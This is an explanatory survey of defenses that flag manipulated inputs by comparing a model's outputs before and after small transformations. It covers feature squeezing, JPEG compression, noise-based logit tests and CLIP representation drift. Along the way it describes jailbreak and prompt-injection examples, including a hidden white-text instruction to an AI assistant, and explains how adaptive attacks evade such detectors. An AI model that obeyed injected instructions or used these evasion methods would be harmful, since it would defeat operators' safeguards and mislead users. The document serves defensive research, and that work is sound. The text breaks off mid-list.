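# Instability under small input changes as a sign of manipulated inputs

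## Manipulated inputs and the test by small changes

People can alter or compose an input to make a machine-learning model go badly wrong. One family of defenses looks for such manipulated inputs by changing the input slightly and running the model again. The change, or transformation, should leave the relevant content intact. It may be noise, blur or compression for an image, and swapped characters or a paraphrase for text. If the two results differ more than such a small change should cause, the defense treats the input as suspect. Researchers developed the idea on image classifiers, and others have since extended it to language models and to models that process images and text together.

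Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, started with a photograph of a lizard, which an image classifier labelled "agama" with probability 0.99. They then changed every pixel value by 1/255, up or down, whichever raised the classifier's error. The picture looked the same to a human eye, but the classifier now gave "rock crab" a probability of 0.93 and "agama" 0.00006. When they saved the altered picture as a JPEG of quality 75, an ordinary setting, the label went back to "agama", with probability 0.96.

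The lizard is a favourable case, but not a rare one. On the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the classifier's accuracy was 58% on untouched images, 23% after the attack, and 48% when the attacked images were compressed. Compression therefore recovered 25 of the 35 percentage points lost to the attack.

### Three kinds of attack

The altered lizard is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, usually by optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) also require that the input still look valid to a human. They illustrate this with the best-known image in the field, a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after faint noise is added.

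A jailbreak prompt is designed to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The oldest kind is handwritten. For example, a pupil might tell a school's homework helper, which is trained to withhold finished answers, to play a retired teacher who reads the answer key aloud. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes two newer kinds. In one, a program with access to the model's internals searches for a suffix that makes refusal unlikely, which produces an unreadable string of characters. In the other, a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt, which produces ordinary conversation. A defense that swaps a few characters may stop the unreadable string from working, but a role-play story keeps its meaning after the same change.

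Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, in order to redirect it from the user's task. For example, a recipe page might include white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to end its summary with a joke about pirates. A user who asks for a summary then gets the joke as well. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this version indirect in its published terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), because it also counts injections that the user types in. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, which overrides the user's wishes, from jailbreaking, which overrides the model designer's.

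### The general form of the test

Write x for the input, t for the transformation, f for the model and D for some measure of the distance between two results. The defense computes

D(f(x), f(t(x)))

and raises an alarm when this number, the instability score, exceeds a threshold. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, gave the test this shape for image classifiers, comparing predictions before and after a reduction in colour depth or a light blur. The defender does not have to know the right answer, and needs no collection of attacks to learn from. The price is at least one more run of the model for every input.

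In the crudest version, f returns only the label, and D is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. This can miss large changes in probability. A picture whose top probability drops from 0.99 to 0.51 under compression may keep its label and score 0. Comparing the full lists of probabilities keeps this information. Xu and colleagues add up the absolute differences over all the classes, which gives a score between 0 (identical predictions) and 2 (complete certainty in two different classes). For the attacked lizard, "agama" contributes 0.96. "Rock crab" falls from 0.93 to at most 0.04 and contributes at least 0.89, so the score is at least 1.85.

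A defender with access to the model's internals can instead measure representation drift, the distance between the model's internal vectors for an input and for its transformed copy. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one common space. With chatbots, it is natural to compare whole responses. Two replies rarely match word for word even when the input hasn't been manipulated, so D has to be a coarser measure, such as whether only one reply is a refusal or how much the two differ in meaning.

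Because some manipulations break under small changes, a defender can use such changes to neutralise an attack as well as detect it, by transforming every input and using only the model's output on the transformed version. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) proposed JPEG compression for this. In its example, an attack makes a classifier label a stop sign as "max speed 100", and compression restores the correct label. A defender can also try to certify an answer, which means proving that no manipulation up to a stated size could have changed it, or bounding how often one could. A common way to get such a certificate is smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the results, usually by majority vote.

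A method can succeed at one of these uses and fail at another. If compression had changed the lizard's label from "rock crab" to "scorpion", the test would have correctly raised an alarm, but the repaired label would still have been wrong. Neutralising gives an answer without telling the operator that anybody attacked, and a certificate can hold for an input that nobody manipulated.

### Three premises

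Behind the alarm stands an argument with three premises.

1. The transformation leaves the results for ordinary inputs unchanged, or nearly so.
2. The manipulation depends on details that the transformation destroys.
3. The attacker does not, or cannot, make the manipulation survive the transformation.

If all three assumptions hold, a large score suggests a manipulated input and a small score suggests an ordinary one. Xu and colleagues state the first two as conditions that their method must satisfy. The third becomes especially important once an attacker knows about the defense.

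The defense produces false alarms when ordinary inputs are unstable, and they always are to some degree. Dziugaite and colleagues found that JPEG compression also lowered the classifier's average confidence on clean photographs, though it hardly affected those the classifier had labeled confidently. Das and colleagues found that as they compressed attacked images harder, the attack's success first fell and then rose again, which they attributed partly to compression artefacts. Text has a similar problem, since altering one character can turn a part number or a line of code into a different one. The defender therefore needs a change strong enough to break the manipulation without disturbing ordinary inputs, and such a strength may not exist.

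Whether small changes undo a manipulation has to be tested by experiment. Dziugaite and colleagues took the exact changes that compression had made to an attacked image, shuffled them at random across the image, and added them back. The disturbance was the same size as before but had lost its structure. Accuracy fell to 7%, well below the 23% for the attacked images alone, so a disturbance of the same size was not enough to restore accuracy. Their tentative explanation is that natural photographs occupy a small region in the space of all possible pixel patterns, that the attack pushes an image out of this region, and that compression pushes the image back towards it. They say they do not know why compression works when it does.

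Compression did not always work either. With steps five times as large, it raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and with steps ten times as large, only from 9% to 17%. No attacker had prepared for compression in these tests. Larger steps in the same direction were enough for the manipulation to survive it, and a manipulation that survives gets a low score, so the test does not flag it.

Fragility can also be a misleading sign of manipulation. *Beyond False Stability* reports that adversarial images drift slightly less than clean ones under weak random noise, an effect known as false stability, and that the order reverses as the noise grows. A detector that flags high drift under weak noise would therefore tend to flag clean images rather than adversarial ones.

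The remaining premise concerns what the attacker does about the defense. A standard technique, expectation over transformation, optimises the manipulation over a range of transformations at once so that it still works after any of them. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, used it to build fake portraits for a competition, simulating JPEG compression inside the attack so that the manipulation would survive it. For each of 15 of the 17 deepfake detectors they tested, at least 95% of their images evaded detection. The manipulation was much weaker against detectors that first cropped the image to the face, though how much weaker varied by detector. Within their limit on visible change, they could not make one image succeed both whole and cropped. Claiming that attackers do not adapt to a defense is therefore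 different from claiming that they cannot, and evidence for either claim is poor evidence for the other.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is designed without regard to the defense it will meet, whereas an adaptive attack targets the particular defense in place. To beat the test by small changes, an adaptive attacker must make the model give the wrong result while keeping the instability score under the threshold. This is harder than only causing the wrong result, and the only way to find out how much harder is to attempt it.

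Results from other kinds of defenses suggest caution about tests that use static attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed injection templates with procedures that revise the injection after observing its effect. On one small language model, the success rate of the best attack on each defense averaged 21.7% with fixed templates and 41.8% with adaptive procedures. Nasr and colleagues, using large computing budgets and human attackers, broke 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defenses, while the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. The 12 defenses use a variety of techniques, so the result does not show that any given transformation test will be broken, but it does show that a near-zero success rate for a static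 attack is weak evidence that a defense works.

### Counting alarms

The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Both depend on the same score threshold, so lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. Xu and colleagues used only harmless images to set their threshold, choosing a level that no more than 5% of those images exceeded, and then measured how many attacks scored above it.

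Researchers often evaluate a score across all thresholds using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Kim and colleagues measured how much a deepfake detector's output shifted after a light median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. The shift separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the attack. Of the six detectors they tried, all built on the same underlying model, only one gave a reliable signal across the attacks, and that signal collapsed at JPEG quality 70.

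A detector with high values of this kind can still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of a million inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 manipulated ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 50,900 alarms, about 2%, are real. On a test set that is half attacks, as research test sets often are, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

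In general, if p is the share of manipulated inputs, d the detection rate and q the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

dp / (dp + q(1 − p)).

With p at 1 in 1,000, raising detection to 100% leaves precision at about 2%. Cutting false positives from 5% to 0.1% instead raises it to 49%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar figure, 47.4%, for a defense that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 0.1% of harmless cases. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, credits the point to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions and thinks the computer security field has still not absorbed it.

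The same arithmetic applies however the score is produced, and it affects other kinds of detectors in practice. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a prompt-injection classifier that flagged only about 1% of ordinary harmless text. Its precision fell from 89% with nine harmless inputs per attack to 7% with 999. The kind of harmless input also matters, as the same classifier flagged 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security or on instructions to models. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, and its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how closely the harmless cases resembled attacks. For a transformation test, the difficult harmless cases would be those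 near the model's decision boundary or those whose meaning depends on a small detail.

An operator can tolerate more or fewer false alarms depending on what an alarm triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a callback before a large money transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. An operator using a transformation test also has a milder option than blocking, which is to use the result already computed for the transformed copy.

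## Comparing a classifier's predictions before and after a transformation

A greyscale pixel in an ordinary image file can take 256 values, but people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. The extra values give an attacker who can adjust every pixel far more room to search for a manipulation. Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing limits that room by making the image coarser, so that many slightly different images become the same one. The squeezed image serves as the transformed copy in the test. The classifier doesn't change, so an operator can add the method to an existing system without retraining.

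### Three ways to squeeze an image

To reduce colour depth from 8 bits to i bits, the program multiplies each pixel value, scaled between 0 and 1, by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With four bits the multiplier is 15, so a value of 0.520 becomes 7.8, rounds to 8 and ends up as 0.533. If an attacker raises that pixel by 2/255, to 0.528, it becomes 7.92 and still rounds to 8, so the rounding removes the attacker's change. A pixel at 0.565 is closer to a rounding boundary. The same increase raises its multiplied value from 8.48 to 8.59, so it rounds to 9 instead of 8, and a change of 0.008 grows to 0.067. If pixel values are evenly spread, this happens to about 12% of pixels, and rounding removes the change from the other 88%.

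On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, one bit per pixel is enough. Every pixel becomes black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. This removes even a change of 0.3 from any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel's value with the median of the values in a small window. A 2×2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues use the greater. If the four values are 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 1.00, the result is 0.43 and the white dot disappears. Rounding would have left the dot in place, because 1.00 is a permitted value at any colour depth.

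Non-local smoothing takes the patch around each pixel, searches a larger area for similar patches, and replaces the original patch with their average. Noise that averages to zero cancels out, while edges survive because the similar patches share them. A setting such as 13-3-2 means a 13×13 search area, 3×3 patches and a filter strength of 2. Xu and colleagues did not use this squeezer on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

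They also suggested lossy compression as a squeezer but did not test it. Dziugaite and colleagues had already found that JPEG compression undoes the effect of some adversarial perturbations, and their averages roughly indicate the signal a detector could have used. With the smallest perturbation, the classifier gave the original label a mean probability of 0.13 before compression and 0.41 after it. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the other classes together lost the 0.28 that the original label gained, so the absolute differences over all classes summed to at least 0.56 on average. With a perturbation ten times as large, the original label's mean probability was 0.04 both before and after compression.

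### From predictions to a score

Xu and colleagues compute the L1 distance between the two lists of class probabilities, a score from 0 to 2. Half of this score is the share of probability that has moved between classes.

An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, and different squeezers suit different attacks. Xu and colleagues therefore compute the score for several squeezers and keep the largest score. The following invented example has three classes, two squeezers and two images. Both images show a cat, but an attacker has altered one so that the classifier labels it "dog".

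| Image | Version | Cat | Dog | Frog | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | – |
| Clean | 5-bit colour | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Clean | 2×2 median | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Attacked | Original | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | – |
| Attacked | 5-bit colour | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Attacked | 2×2 median | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.50 |

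The clean image scores 0.20 and the attacked one 1.50. Colour reduction alone would hardly have separated them (0.02 against 0.22), but the median filter undid the attack, and its score is the maximum. The drawback of using the maximum is that a clean image's score comes from whichever squeezer did the most damage.

Because no more than 5% of clean training images may exceed the threshold, its value indicates how much squeezing changes a classifier's predictions on clean images. On MNIST's handwritten digits the threshold was 0.0029, so moving only about 0.15% of the probability between classes was enough to trigger an alarm. It was 1.14 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and 1.21 on ImageNet. For roughly one clean photograph in twenty, at least one mild squeezer moved more than half the probability between classes. The assumption that predictions on ordinary inputs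 stay stable is therefore nearly exact for digits but much less accurate for photographs.

With a high threshold, the detector can miss an attacked image even when the filter restores the correct label. Suppose the median filter had changed the prediction for the attacked cat image only to 0.50 cat, 0.45 dog and 0.05 frog. The label would have returned to "cat", but the score would have been 0.94, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold, so the detector would not have flagged the image.

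Squeezing images too much makes the test nearly useless. When CIFAR-10 images were reduced to one-bit colour, so many clean ones changed class that the detection threshold rose to 1.9997, and the detector caught only 1.3% of attacks.

### What feature squeezing detected in 2017

Xu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset and attacked them with up to eleven published attacks. Some of these limit the largest change to any one pixel, others the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, and others the number of pixels changed. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that changed the lizard's label to rock crab. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats it in smaller steps. The most advanced at the time were three attacks by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which use slow optimisation to find a very small change that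 still fools the classifier. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

They added an equal number of clean images, used half of the whole set to fix the threshold, and measured on the other half.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2×2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
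| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

The detection rate covers only attacks that fooled the classifier. The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attacks, which could help an operator notice somebody searching for one that works. A threshold fitted to about 450 images is only approximate, and the false-positive rate on ImageNet exceeded the 5% target. The choice of squeezers was a greater source of bias than the choice of threshold. Xu and colleagues tried several combinations and reported the one that detected the attacks best, so the figures are somewhat favourable even for these attacks.

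Detection rates differ greatly between attacks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the rates on CIFAR-10, with each squeezer's threshold set for 5% false positives. For the Carlini–Wagner attacks, it shows the versions that target the next class in the list.

| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner, largest change | Carlini–Wagner, overall size | Carlini–Wagner, few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
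| 4-bit colour | 12.5% | 15.0% | 81.1% | 93.6% | 19.2% |
| 2×2 median | 18.8% | 55.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Non-local (13-3-2) | 12.5% | 37.5% | 84.9% | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Best combination | 20.8% | 55.0% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.1% |

Colour reduction works against small changes spread over many pixels but fails when an attack changes a few pixels a lot. The median filter removes such isolated pixels. The difference is clearest on MNIST, where one-bit colour raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack that limits the largest change, but left it at 0% on images from the attack that changes few pixels. A 3×3 median filter raised accuracy on the images with few changed pixels to between 59% and 67%. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detected 83.6% of the successful attacks, almost as many as the best combination, which detected 84.5%.

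The poor results on FGSM and BIM are surprising, because these are older and cruder attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that they make larger changes, which mild squeezers can't remove. That explanation fits FGSM, but it fits their measurements of BIM poorly. On CIFAR-10, BIM's largest change to any pixel averaged 0.008. The Carlini–Wagner attack that limits the same quantity averaged 0.012 to 0.014, yet the detector caught nearly all of its images. Each detection rate comes from only about 50 images, but a gap between 55% and 98% is too wide to be due to chance.

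Detection depends as much on how stable the classifier is on clean images as on the attack. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used only the 2×2 median filter. It detected 99.3% of attacks on MNIST with 1.7% false positives, and 95.3% on CIFAR-10 but with 20.3% false positives. They attributed the high false-positive rate to the CIFAR-10 classifier, which labelled only 78.3% of clean images correctly and gave unstable predictions for many of them. With the later classifier, which was 94.8% accurate, the same filter detected at least 97.9% of every kind of Carlini–Wagner attack at the 5% setting.

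Xu and colleagues also ran their detector at stricter settings to compare it with MagNet, which uses a trained neural network instead of fixed filters. At a false positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 78.8% of successful attacks and MagNet caught 95.6%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 61.9% and MagNet caught 50.5%. Feature squeezing misses more attacks at the stricter setting, but that setting is still the better choice for many operators. If 1 input in 1,000 is manipulated, it raises the share of MNIST alarms that are real from about 2% to about 16%.

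These figures all describe 2017 attacks at the strengths Xu and colleagues chose. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already defeated the detector with attacks designed against it.

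In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) used feature squeezing as a baseline for their own detector. On CIFAR-10, it distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 86.0% accuracy for a Carlini–Wagner attack and 82.7% for AutoAttack, a newer standard suite of attacks. Accuracy was 60.9% for FGSM and 53.7% for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a classifier on many different images. Guessing would give 50%. None of these attacks was designed to evade feature squeezing.

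### Testing the direction of the change

The L1 distance measures how much the probabilities change, regardless of which class gains. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) instead add random noise to the input and test whether the prediction shifts towards one particular class. Noise alone seldom restores the correct label of an attacked image. In their experiments, it raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but on average never enough to make it the most probable. They therefore look for a shift towards the true class, even when the predicted label stays the same.

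The test works on the classifier's raw class scores, or logits, which the classifier converts into probabilities in its last step. Call the predicted class y and any other class z. The gap between them is

f_z(x) − f_y(x),

which equals the logarithm of the probability of z divided by the probability of y. It is negative, because y is in the lead. The procedure has four steps.

1. Add random noise to the image and record how far the gap moves. A positive movement means that z is catching up.
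2. Repeat this with many samples of noise and take the average movement.
3. Subtract the mean movement for clean images of class y, and divide by the standard deviation of those movements. Call the result ḡ_{y,z}.
4. Compare ḡ_{y,z} with a threshold τ_{y,z} for that pair of classes, and flag the image if any class z reaches its threshold.

The third step is necessary because noise also makes a classifier slightly less certain about clean images, and the effect is larger for some pairs of classes than for others. For example, noise may shift the prediction for a clean photograph of a dog towards "cat" because the two look alike. Each pair therefore has its own mean, standard deviation and threshold, giving 90 sets of values for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

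Take another attacked photograph of a cat, again with invented numbers. The classifier gives it scores of 4 for cat, 7 for dog and 1 for frog, so it answers "dog". With noise the average scores are 4.9, 6.4 and 0.9. The gap between dog and cat has moved from −3 to −1.5, and the gap between dog and frog from −6 to −5.5. Suppose that for clean dogs both gaps move by 0.3 on average, with standard deviations of 0.3 for cat and 0.4 for frog. The standardised movements are then

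(1.5 − 0.3) / 0.3 = 4 for cat, and (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.5 for frog.

With thresholds of 2.5 the test flags the image, and the movement points to "cat" as the true label.

Comparing labels would have missed this attack, since "dog" still has the highest score. The L1 distance would probably have missed it too. Converted to probabilities, the scores change from 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00 to 0.18, 0.81 and 0.00, a distance of 0.27, which is far below the threshold of 1.14 that feature squeezing used on CIFAR-10. The gap and the L1 distance differ partly because the gap uses a logarithm. When one class's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the probability of a confidently predicted top class falls by the same amount, the gap changes by 2.3, while the L1 distance is about 0.002.

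The direction of the change also helps correct the prediction. The simplest rule is to choose the class that exceeds its threshold by the most. Roth and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier for each predicted label to estimate the true class from the standardised movements towards all the other classes. Feature squeezing has no such step, so an operator who wants a corrected label has to use the classifier's prediction for a squeezed copy.

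### Results of the noise test

Roth and colleagues attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is BIM from a random starting point. They chose the smallest limit on pixel changes at which nearly every attack succeeded, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. They drew 256 samples for each type and strength of noise, then decided whether to flag the image by a vote across the noise sources. This takes far more computation than testing a few squeezed copies, though they saw no large loss in performance with a single well-chosen noise source and fewer samples.

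On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of attacked images for the largest of three networks, with 0.2% false positives. For the two smaller networks, it detected 95.0% and 93.8%, with 0.8% and 1.4% false positives. On five ImageNet networks, it detected between 99.6% and 99.9%, with between 0.3% and 1.9% false positives.

The recovered labels were nearly as good. The largest CIFAR-10 network classified 96.2% of clean images and 2.6% of attacked ones correctly. With the correction, those figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Xu and colleagues classified only the median-filtered copy, which raised their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on attacked images from 2% to 77% but lowered it on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%. The filter alters every image, whereas the noise test keeps the original prediction unless it flags the image.

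Unlike feature squeezing, the noise test used attacked images to set its thresholds, which were chosen to give the highest detection rate within the permitted false-positive rate. The small classifiers that recover the label were also trained on PGD images. Roth and colleagues therefore tried attacks not used to train the label-recovery step. The method still worked, with some loss. Against a Carlini–Wagner attack on the middle-sized network, the detection rate was 91.6%, the false-positive rate was 4.8%, and accuracy after correction was 77.9%.

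The noise-test paper compares its method with feature squeezing, and each does better on one attack. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 100% of attacks from one Carlini–Wagner variant and the noise test detected 91.6%, both at just under 5% false positives. For PGD, the paper reports 55% detection for feature squeezing and 99% for the noise test, with a lower false-positive rate for the noise test. But the 55% comes from the original feature-squeezing paper, which used a different network and a weaker attack, with pixel changes of about 2/255 instead of 8/255. The gap is large enough that the noise test probably did better on this kind of attack, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

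Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reproduced the main result on another CIFAR-10 network. With enough noise, the test caught 96% to 97% of ordinary attacks at 1% false positives. With noise a tenth as strong as the lowest level that worked, it caught 38%. They then trained a small neural network on the class scores before and after noise, and it caught 97.8% with the same weak noise. The scores evidently carried more information about these attacks than the movement towards a single class did. But adversarial images do not always show that movement. When Hosseini and colleagues designed an attack to imitate the scores of clean images, the original test's detection rate fell to 2.2% or less, even at 5% false positives.

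Later detectors measure the change in a classifier's prediction against a different baseline. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) use clean images to learn transformations that disturb the classifier's internal layers but leave its predictions nearly unchanged. One of their two scores rises when the prediction changes a lot relative to the internal layers. On CIFAR-10, this score alone reached an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.996 against five standard attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

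## When manipulated inputs are less stable than ordinary ones, and when they are more stable

The usual reason to expect a small change to undo a manipulation is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and an attack moves an image across the border between two regions, called the decision boundary. If the image lands just past the boundary, a small random change can easily move it back.

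### Distance to the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, this argument is exact. With two classes, the classifier computes w·x + b from the pixel values x, a list of weights w and a constant b, and picks one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is flat, and an image's distance from it is

d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Suppose a defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can change the label. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, so the label flips with probability

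Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Distance from the boundary | Chance that one noisy copy flips | Chance that at least one of ten flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 46% | 99.8% |
| σ | 16% | 82% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 1.3% |

Suppose a clean photograph lies 3σ from the decision boundary, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. If an attacker moves it 3.1σ straight towards the boundary, it lands 0.1σ past it, and noise restores the original label in almost half of all copies. The test nearly always detects this attack. If the attacker instead moves the photograph 6σ, less than twice as far, it lands 3σ past the boundary and is exactly as stable as the original, so the test cannot distinguish it from a clean image. Attackers can aim for such a margin, for instance by requiring the wrong class to lead by a set amount.

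The same calculation shows why clean images tolerate noise much larger than an attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with standard deviation σ has a total length of about 55σ. Nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect, whereas the attacker moves the image the full 3.1σ straight toward the boundary.

However, distance to the boundary does not explain the results in real networks. Roth and colleagues measured how far clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images were from the nearest boundary, using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest way across. The average distance was 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for attacked ones. The straight line from a clean image to its attacked version crossed the boundary 43% of the way along on average, so the attacked images lay well past it. By distance alone, attacked images should have been slightly more stable than clean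 ones, yet the noise test detected 95% of the attacks on this network.

The missing factor is curvature. In a linear classifier, noise raises the gap between two class scores as often as it lowers it, so the average movement is zero, however close the image is to the boundary. For a smooth function g and weak noise, the average movement is approximately

(σ²/2) × (the sum of the second derivatives of g with respect to each pixel),

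which is zero only if the curvatures in different directions cancel out or there are none. The noise test averages this kind of movement over many noisy copies. When an attacked image's scores shift steadily towards the true class, they reveal how the classifier bends around that image. They would not shift steadily if the image were merely close to a flat boundary.

Roth and colleagues describe the region around an attacked image as a cone. They plotted the probability of the true class across planes containing the direction of the attack and a random direction at right angles to it. The attacked image sat in a narrow region with the true class on either side, so a step sideways in almost any direction made the true class more likely. They also found that the distance from an attacked image to its original was only about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. This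 helps explain why noise favours the original class over some third one.

### Drift in a model's internal vectors

Class scores are only the last step of a model's computation. CLIP, for example, has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. To classify a picture, it compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. The image's vector does not depend on the list of classes, so a defender can measure how it moves without choosing any labels. In symbols, the representation drift that *Beyond False Stability* measures is

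τ(x) = ‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖,

where F is the image encoder and T the transformation.

The first use of drift to detect attacks on CLIP treated low drift as the warning sign. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) measured drift as a fraction of the original vector's length. They sampled 100 images from each of 16 datasets and attacked them with PGD, changing no pixel by more than 1/255. Under random noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the attacked images drifted less than the clean ones, which they called false stability. Under stronger noise, the drift of the attacked images grew disproportionately, while that of the clean images rose steadily.

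They explain the effect with a first-order approximation. For small noise n,

F(x + n) ≈ F(x) + J(x)n,

where J(x) is the matrix of the encoder's first derivatives at x. The drift is then about ‖J(x)n‖. An attack such as PGD repeatedly follows the direction in which the classification error rises fastest. Xing and colleagues argue that it therefore ends at a point where the encoder has already responded strongly in that direction, and that random noise has only a tiny component along it.

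The argument is incomplete, because random noise has an equally tiny component along any single direction at a clean image. The drift depends on the response in all directions together. If every pixel's noise has variance s², the average squared drift is s² times the sum of the squared entries of J. False stability therefore means that this sum is smaller at the attacked image, and the argument does not show why it should be. The measured drift is better evidence for the effect than the derivation is.

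The approximation also cannot explain why stronger noise can change whether clean or attacked images drift less. It makes drift proportional to the noise, so doubling the noise would double the drift of both. A change of order has to come from curvature, as the shift in Roth and colleagues' class scores did.

The finding may also depend on the model. Xing and colleagues note that Boxi Wu and colleagues reported the opposite in 2021, with attacked images less stable than clean ones under small noise. Wu's defense ran on adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from attacked images paired with their correct labels, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

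### Where the order reverses

*Beyond False Stability* measures the drift under much stronger noise. Its main experiments use a version of CLIP trained on a large public collection of images and captions, and eight datasets ranging from pets and flowers to satellite images and human actions. The attack was 100 steps of PGD with a limit of 4/255. Attacked images drifted less than clean ones under weak uniform noise, but much more under strong noise.

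The crossover appeared in several settings: with Gaussian noise, with attack limits of 1/255 and 8/255, with the original CLIP model, and on ImageNet and four of its variants. It also appeared with an attack that ignores labels and pushes the image's internal features as far as possible from their original values. Strong changes of colour and geometry also separated clean images from attacked ones. The attacker knew nothing about the defense in any of these experiments.

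The paper's explanation is that clean images occupy a broad region of CLIP's vector space and moderate noise moves them around within it, while an attack traps an image in a small, isolated pocket outside that region. Weak noise leaves the attacked image in the pocket, so its vector hardly moves. Strong noise pushes the image out, and its vector moves a long way back towards the region of clean images.

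The measurements fit this account. As the noise increased, the vectors of attacked images became steadily more like those of equally noisy clean images. CLIP also classified 60.5% of the attacked images correctly with uniform noise of up to 48/255, compared with 0.01% without noise. Heavy noise therefore evidently undid many of the attacks, rather than only making all pictures look alike to the encoder.

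*Beyond False Stability* tested two adversarially trained versions of CLIP and found that clean and attacked images drifted by similar amounts at every noise level. The paper takes this as support for its account, since adversarial training should remove the pockets. But the difference may have shrunk simply because these models barely respond to noise, so neither kind of image drifts much. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial training made CLIP orders of magnitude less sensitive to small changes in clean images.

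Either way, drift gives no useful sign of attacks on such a model, and attacks still cause errors. The two adversarially trained models classified only 49.9% and 25.9% of attacked images correctly, although some of their errors would have occurred without an attack.

### Drift as a switch for other defenses

Both CLIP papers use drift to decide which images to treat. Xing and colleagues call their treatment a test-time counterattack. It works as follows.

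1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure the relative drift.
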